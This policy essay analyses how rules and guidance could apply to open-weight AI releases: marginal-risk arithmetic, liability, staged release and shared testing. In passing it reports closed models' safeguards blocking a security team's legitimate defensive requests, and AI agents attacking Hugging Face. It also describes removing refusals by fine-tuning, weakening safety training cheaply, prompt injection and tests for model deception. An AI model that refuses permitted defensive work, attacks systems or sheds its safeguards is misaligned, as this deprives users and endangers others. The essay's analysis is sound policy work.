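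Two disagreements would remain. Jung wanted developers to weigh the benefits of openness when deciding whether to publish, which could make more risk acceptable for an open model than for a closed one. That changes the goal as well as the means of meeting it. The AI Alliance and SIIA wanted hosts and deployers to do more of the work, so a standard would also need to specify who is responsible for each goal.

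### Exempting open release

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues for a broad exemption for open-source developers. It recommends no restrictions on open-source development, and no liability for developers when others misuse their models, as long as the models as built do not encourage misuse. Developers that knowingly used illegal data or built an illegal model would lose this protection. Governments would regulate improper use, and developers would follow good practice voluntarily.

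The best argument for this approach is that many harms are easier to prevent by means other than restricting models. Bommasani and colleagues note that someone spreading disinformation still has to get it past online platforms, and that email filters and browsers stop many phishing attacks whether a person or a model wrote the text. A would-be bioterrorist needs equipment, laboratory skill and biological materials. If controls at these points work, restricting models adds little protection and takes away the benefits of open release.

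But these controls vary in quality, and the argument dates from 2023, when models were far weaker. A complete exemption also applies no matter how dangerous a model is. The EU avoids this problem by excluding systemic-risk models from its open-source exemption.

NTIA advised the government to monitor open models before restricting them, but did not propose a permanent exemption. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency thought the evidence was too weak to decide whether to restrict the models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the extra risks substantially outweighed the extra benefits. It also proposed criteria for deciding which models should be tested before developers publish the weights, with the results made public where possible.

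A central idea was the "policymaking runway", the time between when a capability appears in closed models and when it appears in open ones. The government could test leading closed models to learn what open models would soon be able to do. By that reasoning, the White House's tests of closed models also provide early warning about open ones. But the runway is now only a few months, and a legislature would struggle to pass a restriction in that time.

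NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. This is the main weakness of its approach, since waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it. NTIA also recognised that evidence that a model is dangerous may emerge only after release.

### Stricter conditions above a danger threshold

Several groups want open developers to meet a higher standard than closed ones, but only for highly capable models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested that governments could require risk assessments and specify the conditions for open release. Özcan and colleagues would let developers release a model more openly as they demonstrate its safety. They observed that one company can publish, with little evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also noted that Meta released the weights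 of its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Tse and colleagues would set lower danger thresholds for open models. They point out that people who can't modify a model themselves can download a version whose refusals a skilled team has removed. They also consider how well society can withstand the resulting harm. A capability that was too dangerous to release when hospitals had weak defences might become acceptable once those defences improved.

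They would set safety requirements according to how capable a model is compared with the best closed models. An open model that surpassed them would need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level would need standard evaluations, and one well below it could use simpler tests and community oversight. This would spare most university projects the heavier requirements. However, a model well below the 2026 frontier may be more dangerous than anything available in 2024, so the lighter requirements also need a fixed limit on dangerous abilities.

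Supporters of open release object that no one can set the threshold accurately, and that restrictions favour established companies. The threshold also matters most where risks are least understood. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* acknowledges that risks behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, but that those at the frontier may be unfamiliar. Uncertainty is a reason to test more, but it doesn't show how much evidence of safety a developer should need before publishing.

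### Calculating marginal risk

All five answers depend partly on how much risk open release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
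5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Some researchers, for instance, had shown that a model could produce dangerous information but had not checked what people could already find online. Several of the framework's creators worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but the framework can also count against openness. They concluded that open image models added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could adapt the models to depict specific individuals.

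In cybersecurity, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, and they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this. GLM-5.3's exploits and the attacks that British officials reported in November have made that judgement out of date.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the answer depends on what is already available. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain cyberattack, and without AI, 2% of them, or 20, succeed. A new model raises the success rate to 10% for anyone who can use it freely. If the developer offers the model through an API, safeguards stop 90% of the attackers from using it. If the developer publishes the weights, all 1,000 can use it.

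If no comparable open model exists, the API release leads to 28 successful attacks. Of these, 10 come from the 100 people who get past the safeguards, and 18 come from the other 900, who don't have the model's help. Publishing the weights instead leads to 100 successful attacks.

Now suppose an open model with a 9% success rate already exists, so attackers succeed 90 times a year before the new release. The 900 people blocked by the API's safeguards can use the older model instead.

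| Situation | Before release | After API release | After publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable open model | 20 | 28 | 100 |
| Comparable open model available | 90 | 91 | 100 |

In the first situation, publishing the weights adds 80 attacks. In the second, the same model adds only 10. The difference between the two release methods falls from 72 attacks to 9. In general:

extra attacks from choosing weights over an API = attackers × share stopped by the API's safeguards × improvement over the best tool already available

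For the first situation, this is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.08 = 72. If the safeguards stopped only 40% of attackers, the difference would be 32. Kapoor and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that closed release is safe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

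The formula also shows why it is a mistake, though a common one, to assume that an open model adds no risk if an equally capable closed model is already available. If the closed model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, releasing the open model would still add 72 attacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on one biology test, while other open models performed comparably to gpt-oss. The comparison with other open models is a better guide to marginal risk, because anyone could already download them.

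The calculation leaves out defence. If defenders used the new model to halve every attacker's success rate, open release in the first situation would lead to 50 attacks. If they could do the same through the API, there would be only 14. Openness reduces risk only when it gives defenders enough extra help to outweigh what it gives attackers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the other benefits of open release or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

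### Does each release excuse the next?

A developer might set its limit at ten additional successful attacks a year. In the first situation, it could not publish the weights, because they would add 80. But eight developers might each publish a slightly better model that raises the success rate by one percentage point. Each release would add ten successful attacks, so all eight would stay within the limit. After all eight releases, attackers would succeed 100 times a year, the same result as the single release that would have exceeded the limit.

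Critics are therefore right that a marginal-risk test lets developers use each release to justify the next, if every release becomes part of the baseline. Bengio and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, since neither can be withdrawn. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can pass the test by taking smaller steps, and that the total risk grows faster when many companies do so at once.

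Closed developers use similar comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models when assessing risk. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them in some circumstances to weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues say a regulator would be unlikely to accept that argument from an aircraft manufacturer. They add that total risk might grow even when two models look alike, because more people may encounter an unsafe model and an attacker may combine two models with different strengths.

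One remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they use a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or one that includes the most dangerous models already available. In the example, the second small release would exceed the limit under the first kind of baseline, because it would bring the total increase to 20 attacks. The state laws in California and New York take a related approach by excluding information available from sources other than AI models.

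A fixed baseline has a drawback too, because it can block a release that wouldn't increase attacks. Suppose attackers already have the model with a 9% success rate, and a university wants to publish one with a 5% rate. Attackers would have no reason to switch. But compared with a world without AI, the release would appear to add 30 attacks, so the university would have to withhold it.

A two-step standard could avoid both problems. A developer could publish a model that adds nothing to what people can already do with public models. For any other release, the developer would compare the new total with the fixed baseline. Under this rule, the university could publish its weaker model, but developers could not reach the dangerous one through eight small steps. The rule would still allow harmful releases if the tests missed an ability or if models were more dangerous in combination.

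It would also seem unfair to the developer whose small addition exceeded the limit, since earlier developers caused most of the increase. But publishing the weights would still add harm that nobody could reverse. NTIA wrote that considering marginal risk does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model just because "equally unsafe systems already exist". Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the combined trend periodically, which a government or industry body could do more easily than a single developer.

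### Would developers choose a release method to avoid duties?

Any standard that treats release methods differently gives developers a reason to choose the method with lighter requirements. This incentive is probably weak for companies that sell access to leading models. A closed developer could avoid the White House's review of up to 30 days by publishing its weights, but it would then have to compete with every host that offered the same model. There seems to be no documented case of a company publishing weights to avoid review.

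The incentive to avoid review by publishing the weights is stronger for a developer that already plans to publish them. It could offer the model through an API first, to find problems while it can still withhold the weights. If officials treated the model as closed during this stage, the developer might face a review that it could avoid by publishing immediately, so the exemption for open models would discourage a useful precaution. Officials could prevent this by requiring the same testing before anyone outside the company gets access, whatever the planned release method.

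Stricter conditions for open release give developers a reason to keep their models closed. A large company can respond by offering its model only through an API, which may be the intended result, but a university that cannot afford to run an API may release nothing.

Developers can also change how much they publish besides weights. Bommasani and colleagues warn that rules which apply only to public weights would miss a developer that releases its data and code but not its weights, even though hostile groups could use these to train a similar model. Fear of copyright lawsuits may already be making developers more secretive about their data. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that mandatory disclosure may sometimes help, because honest developers would no longer be at a disadvantage.

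### Who should answer for modified versions?

Suppose a developer publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals and uploads the altered version, and a criminal runs that version on a hosting service to plan an attack. The developer, the stranger, the hosting company and the criminal have all contributed.

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* recommends protecting the initial developer from liability if its original model did not encourage misuse. This avoids holding a university liable for a crime it could not see or stop. But removing a model's refusals is easy and common, so a developer can foresee it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* notes that American-style negligence law can already hold people responsible for failing to prevent someone else's foreseeable crime. How courts would apply this to model weights is unsettled.

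A licence that prohibits misuse does not settle the question either. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) finds that open developers face practical and legal barriers to enforcing such terms, though the terms can encourage responsible use. The risk of breaching a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

Responsibility could instead depend on what each party knew and could do. The initial developer would be responsible for its tests, its training data and its decision to publish, including whether it considered the likely modifications. The person who removed the refusals would be responsible for that change, and the hosting company for ignoring clear signs of abuse. A business that put an altered model into a product would be responsible for the product. Gomes points to the EU's product liability rules as one way to do this.

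When the person who altered the model is anonymous or has no money, victims might recover nothing under this division unless the initial developer pays. But a developer that expected to pay might stop publishing even fairly safe models. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that open developers state which safety work they have done and which they expect others to do. This more modest step would help in any case, by keeping a start-up from assuming that someone else has tested for a danger.

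### Do national rules matter when people can download foreign models?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that one country's restrictions cannot stop people from copying model files across borders. He expects that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels and foreign providers. Countries without the computing power to train their own models would also become more dependent on companies abroad.

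His evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on technology they want, but not how many would evade limits on open-weight models or whether evasion would cancel the benefit of those limits.

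The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on which open models are already available. An American ban on Ergo would do little to stop attackers who could download Moonshot's more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro, unless Ergo was better at their task. It would still deprive honest users of an American alternative. But if an American company planned to publish the weights of a model far ahead of every existing open one, a national rule could delay the spread of its abilities until a foreign developer caught up. NTIA considered restrictions most effective before a capability appears in an open model, and said they depended heavily on international agreement.

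National rules can also apply to companies that host foreign models such as K3. A government can require hosts in its territory to monitor for abuse, even if it has no power over Moonshot. Such a rule would not cover private copies or foreign hosts.

Gomes proposes going further by building safeguards into the chips that run AI models. Large training runs would produce a signed record, the most capable models would run only on approved hardware, and chips would have to check in periodically to keep their full abilities. This could restore some oversight of downloaded models, but existing chips would remain in use for years, and a few manufacturers would have to cooperate. It would also reduce the independence that leads people to choose open weights.

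Foreign developers may adopt stricter standards themselves, as Z.AI did when it staged the release of GLM-5.3. This weakens the assumption that if developers in one country show restraint, less careful developers elsewhere will take their place, though other governments cannot hold the company to a voluntary practice.

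## How could guidance be written so that open developers can follow it?

Guidance could set the same goal for every developer, list the measures that count towards it for each release method, and specify who should carry them out. The EU's Code of Practice already does some of this, as did voluntary guidance from 2023. Better drafting would solve most of the problems that come from wording and ease some that come from size. Open developers would still have no control over downloaded copies, so guidance also has to specify when developers should keep the weights private.

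### Advice for each model and release method

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* came out in October 2023, nine months before NIST's first draft. Partnership on AI (PAI) is a non-profit that brings together companies, civil society groups and academics. On its website, a developer chooses one of three kinds of model (specialised, advanced or frontier) and one of four kinds of release (open, restricted, closed or research). The site then shows practices for that combination, usually with a suggested minimum and some optional extras. The advice on monitoring varies a great deal:

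| Model and release | What PAI advises on monitoring |
|---|---|
| Specialised, open | Optional: a light review of public feedback |
| Advanced, open | Minimum: follow user feedback, for example in forums and on sites such as GitHub |
| Frontier, restricted | Minimum: monitor the deployed model continuously, and consider restricting or retiring it if problems arise |
| Frontier, open | No list of practices, only advice to begin with staged release and restricted access |

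A university could follow the monitoring advice for advanced open models with one member of staff. But tailored guidance can still include unrealistic requirements. PAI's minimum for advanced open models includes safety features that people cannot easily remove after release. Refusals are so easy to remove from open-weight models that few developers could honestly say they meet this minimum, unless filtering the training data counts.

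PAI's categories are also out of date. A model can count as frontier if its developer lets it execute commands or act directly in the real world. That was unusual in 2023, but developers now routinely build models, including small ones, to work as agents. Many university laboratories would have to restrict access to their models at first if they followed the guidance literally. Drafters could avoid this by basing the categories on tested abilities and reviewing the categories every year.

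The research category is for experiments and demonstrations that are less finished than commercial products. It would suit a laboratory that publishes a model to illustrate a new training method. Apertus is probably too finished for it, since a Swiss canton already uses the model for translation.

In November 2024, Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* offered this approach as an example for the EU. The Code of Practice later took a similar approach, though its drafters may not have got the idea from PAI.

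### Dividing the work along the supply chain

In April 2024, Partnership on AI (PAI) and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop on who should do what after a developer publishes a model. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) divides 15 measures among initial developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and app developers.

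They give the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The initial developer can screen the training data for harmful material. Both the initial developer and anyone who adapts the model can add filters, and a hosting service can remove versions made for this purpose. An app developer can detect such images and let users report them. Social media companies can limit the spread of the images. If one of these measures fails, another may still prevent some of the harm.

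Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) turned the 15 measures into a checklist for advanced open models. Under this guidance, a host that runs a model should monitor requests and enforce its terms, while a host that only offers the file for download should respond to reports of abuse and make versions built for harm harder to find.

Hosting services could also check a model's documentation and test results before accepting an upload. PAI acknowledges that this would be awkward for projects that update their models often, and that it could make a host look more like a publisher than a neutral platform. It would also be a lot of work. GitHub hosts about 1.6 million AI-related projects, according to its *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024). Hosts could reasonably limit these checks to models above a certain level of capability.

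Srikumar and colleagues warn that when several organisations share a task, each may assume that another is doing it. PAI's own checklist shows how easily this can happen. For monitoring, it lists initial developers and app developers as the main actors and adapters as supporting actors. It leaves out hosting services, although the text below the checklist says that those running models should monitor them directly. For incident reporting, it lists hosting services as both main and supporting actors. Guidance should name one responsible party for each task and say who takes over if that party does not exist or refuses.

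PAI's division of duties is voluntary, and the California and New York laws do not cover hosts. A developer that has a commercial relationship with a host can ask for help in a contract, but a host may have no reason to sign one if the licence lets anyone run the model, as Apache 2.0 does.

### Rewriting "monitor and respond to misuse"

NIST's drafts allow an alternative practice only if it works at least as well as the recommended one, which rules out every substitute for monitoring downloaded copies. Guidance could instead allow the best available measure, even if it is weaker, and require the developer to count the difference as extra risk when deciding whether to publish the model. An open developer could then comply by reading forums, for example, without having to claim falsely that this works as well as seeing every request.

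The part of the practice that applies to every developer could read, "Look for serious misuse wherever you can observe your model, and use the powers you have to stop it. Before release, assume that you will not detect the rest." The table shows what this would mean for three developers.

| Developer | Its task | Evidence it would keep | Risk left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | Check requests automatically, investigate alerts, block abusers, repair filters and withdraw the model if necessary | Tests of the detection system, response times, accounts closed and changes made | Misuse that the filters miss, customers hidden behind resellers, and theft of the weights |
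| Large open-weight company | Do the same on its own service. Ask other hosts to monitor and share reports, search public sites for harmful versions, and publish corrected weights | The same records for its own service, agreements with hosts, a log of searches and removal requests, and notes on how incidents changed later releases | Private use, hosts that refuse to help, and old copies that people keep using |
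| University | Keep a reporting address open after the project ends, check chosen forums and model pages on a schedule, pass serious cases to hosts or authorities, and post warnings where people download the model | A dated log of checks and reports, the name of the person responsible, and copies of warnings | Private use, misuse that nobody reports, and delays when staff are away |

An auditor could check all three sets of evidence without expecting the university to have a security team. The university's tasks might take a few hours a month, but someone has to do them for as long as people use the model. A department or library could take over the reporting address when a research grant ends.

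Developers have already tried parts of this, such as the Apertus team's reporting page, and the EU's Code accepts similar methods. But developers cannot learn from the Code or PAI's guidance how much misuse these methods miss. The last column of the table therefore has to affect the release decision. If someone running the university's model on a private computer could use it to help cause a disaster, a well-kept log would not make the model safe to publish.

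### Cheap screening before expensive tests

NIST's allowance for small developers is vague. Drafters could make it more precise by basing the risk limit on what the model can do. The developer's resources would affect only how much paperwork it must complete, how much time it has, and how much outside help it gets. A university with a dangerous model would then face the same risk limit as Amazon with an equally capable one.

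Most small developers could begin with a short series of tests:

1. Use public tests to compare the model with an open-weight model that others have already examined thoroughly.
2. Remove the refusals by fine-tuning and repeat the tests.
3. If the model does better than the comparison model, or comes close to a limit set in advance, bring in experts to imitate a capable attacker.

Thinking Machines used similar methods on a much larger scale before releasing Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, under an Apache 2.0 licence in July 2026. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI checked whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for signs that it might deceive people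 or sabotage their work.

The company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. These versions did not outperform existing open-weight models on the tests of dangerous abilities, and the company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Besides making this comparison, which it did not treat as sufficient, the company considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit.

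Screening models before full testing could save money, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose small developers publish 100 models a year and a full set of tests costs $500,000 per model. Testing every model fully would cost $50 million. If all 100 models instead get a $10,000 screening test and only five then need full tests, the total is $3.5 million.

Screening could miss a dangerous model. If two of the 100 are dangerous and the screening test misses one dangerous model in ten, one will get through every five years on average. Nobody knows the actual miss rate, but a testing body could estimate it by giving full tests to a few randomly chosen models that passed screening. Five full tests would add $2.5 million, and the total would still be far less than the cost of fully testing every model.

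### Shared tests and government help

Small developers should not each have to design a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. A public body could develop one, keep the dangerous details secret, and test models free of charge. This would spare small developers a large fixed cost and give their customers an independent result. Public testing would also fill the gap left by the White House's exemption for open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

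Free testing works only if the agency has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to require CAISI testing before a model's release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to carry out the tests.

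A missed CAISI deadline matters more for an open model, because its developer can do little about a serious problem found after the weights are published. Guidance could have the developer hold back the weights until it has the results, but let it offer the model through a monitored API in the meantime. Developers whose models pass the screening tests should not have to wait, so that an understaffed agency cannot block releases indefinitely.

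The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run tests could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. There are many more open developers, so a government would still need to screen their models to choose which to test.

Shared tests can also protect established companies from competition. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote the tests alone, they might choose methods that assume a model is served through an API or that cost more than a university can pay. Having open developers and independent researchers help write the tests would reduce this risk, as would publishing the pass mark before anyone submits a model.

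### Open safety tools

A start-up can use a shared tool instead of building its own filter. ROOST, a non-profit, develops free online safety tools, and OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of its open-weight model that checks text against a safety policy. Guidance could accept tested tools like these as one way for an app developer to meet a duty to filter harmful content.

Criminals can still leave these tools out. The tools also need regular maintenance, which a one-off grant may not cover. François and colleagues found few safety tests for languages other than English or for images and audio. They also found limited protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A start-up that uses an agent to read customers' emails could install a standard filter and still be exposed to this attack.

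### Documentation templates

Inkling shows why a common template would be useful. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called its model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and found almost nothing of interest in the separate document about training data. Thinking Machines gave a fuller account of its safety tests elsewhere. A template could put the information in one place and make gaps obvious. For an open-weight model, it should cover:

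- test results for the published model and for a version without refusals
- what the developer filtered from the training data, and how
- which safeguards disappear when someone runs the weights without the developer's other software
- what hosts and app developers still need to test
- where to report misuse and find warnings

Hosting services could display the template on each model's page and mark any empty fields. Filling it in would be little work for a careful developer, who should already have the information. But a developer can fill a field with vague text, as the mediocre grades for the EU's training-data summaries suggest, so someone has to read the answers, at least for the most capable models.

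The template should also have a section for what happens after release. Partnership on AI found that companies' documentation and governance have focused on the period before release, leaving the later effects of models poorly understood. An open developer could add reports of misuse and known weaknesses there, though it would never have a complete record.

### Release in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues tie a model's openness to evidence of its safety, but they expect open downloads to remain appropriate for most models. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights only to approved researchers. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of open access were safe, the developer would not release the weights.

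Medical research already uses controlled access. Özcan and colleagues cite UK Biobank and the American database dbGaP, which check researchers before giving them sensitive health or genetic data and require them to protect it. A university could do the same with model weights, perhaps through a national computing centre so that it wouldn't have to check every applicant itself.

When a developer gives model weights only to approved researchers, each approval adds another place to secure. If someone steals the weights from one researcher and posts them online, the developer loses control as completely as if it had published them. Sandboxes reduce this risk, but someone has to pay for the computers, and some research on a model's internal workings may need more access than a sandbox allows.

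Thinking Machines proposes another intermediate step, in which customers fine-tune a model through its Tinker service while the weights stay on the company's computers. The company can monitor customers and cut off their access, although it acknowledges that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than an ordinary API. Vetted security staff could use this stage to build defensive tools before the weights became public.

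Developers have begun to stage their releases, but not consistently. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines put the weights of the larger Inkling model on Hugging Face at launch, but offered only a preview of Inkling-Small and held back its weights until testing was complete.

Neither proposal yet specifies when a model should move from one stage to the next. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, but acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities. Thinking Machines says it still has to work out what evidence would justify the next stage and what should halt a release. Without those rules, a company could describe any delay as a staged release and publish the weights anyway.

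### Protection from lawsuits

A developer may be more willing to follow guidance if doing so helps it in court. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2025 study by Haiman Wong, recommends liability shields that vary with risk. Under one possible design, the developer of a low-risk model would be protected from claims over other people's misuse of it if the developer had published its test results and warnings. The developer of a more capable model would also need to have experts test a version that doesn't refuse requests. Developers of models above a danger threshold would get no protection.

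Such a shield could reassure a university that feared an expensive lawsuit over a model it could not recall, but it could also leave an injured person with nobody to sue except an anonymous criminal. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi argues that liability should not depend on openness, because giving something away does not excuse carelessness. He compares special treatment for open developers to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits.

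In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) also argues for holding open and closed developers to the same standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. The exception could cover a laboratory that publishes an experimental model, but might not cover the universities behind Apertus, because their licence allows commercial use.

A weaker form of protection would answer some of these objections. A court could presume that a developer that followed the guidance had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The same rule would apply to open and closed developers, and the guidance would determine what each had to do. The defence in Texas's AI law already works in a similar way.

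Even this presumption could do harm if the guidance were weak, because developers would have less reason to do more than it required. The presumption should therefore not cover a developer that knew of a serious danger the standard tests had missed. The Institute for Security and Technology goes further and argues that government testing must be backed by liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour.

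### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and the largest closed laboratories want Congress to protect them when they cooperate on security threats such as theft and distillation. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes requiring any laboratory that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

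This would help start-ups and universities that build on other developers' models. They could plan for future releases, and competition between hosts would keep prices low. They might also get simpler licences. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among open-weight releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models have one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

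The published models would have to be better than Chinese alternatives, safe to release and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. According to the proposal, such models are possible but the range is narrow. It is probably very narrow, because the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading closed ones. To beat that model, an American laboratory would have to publish something close to its best recent work.

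A fixed schedule would also put pressure on testers. If a laboratory had to publish a model by June to keep its legal protection, it would have a reason to rush the tests or dispute a bad result in May. The law could avoid this by letting a laboratory keep its protection when it withholds a model that fails, provided that independent testers confirm the failure and the laboratory publishes a safer model when it can.

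It is also unclear how much antitrust protection the laboratories need. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that existing laws would only partly protect agreements to slow AI development. Just Security reports that legal uncertainty keeps company lawyers from approving cooperation on security and may be a bigger problem for start-ups, which have less money for legal advice. But Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

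Small open developers would probably benefit more from clear official guidance on what security information competitors may share than from the full bargain. With that guidance, a university could report a newly found way around a model's safeguards without first hiring an antitrust lawyer. The bargain, which is still only a proposal, would not lower the cost of testing the university's own model.

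### When no safeguard is enough

Some models may be too dangerous to publish even after filtering, expert tests and staged release, and guidance should tell their developers to keep the weights private. Özcan and colleagues say this directly, and describe withholding the weights as responsible governance, not a failure of openness. Guidance should excuse developers from monitoring downloads when they can't do it, but should not treat that inability as a reason to publish.

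The developer should write down its limit on risk before it sees the test results. If the model exceeds the limit, it could:

- offer the model through a monitored service
- let approved researchers use it in a sandbox
- publish a less capable version, or retrain the model without the dangerous material
- publish the research methods and harmless test results without the weights

A university that cannot protect withheld weights from theft should move them to a secure partner or delete them. Public funders could pay for secure storage and a shared service. Without that support, a small laboratory may have to choose between publishing its work and losing access to it.

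Withholding a model can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the security team's requests for help, according to the Manhattan Institute. The team finished its analysis with GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. A developer that keeps a capable model private should therefore have a quick way to give trusted defenders access, including during an emergency.

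One developer's decision may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. But a delay of several months could still give software companies time to fix vulnerabilities.

A developer that holds back a model should review that decision when defences improve or another organisation publishes a similar model. Thinking Machines expects that such changes could make some of the models it holds back safe enough to release. Until then, the developer should compare its model with what people can already download, not with what it expects a competitor to publish.
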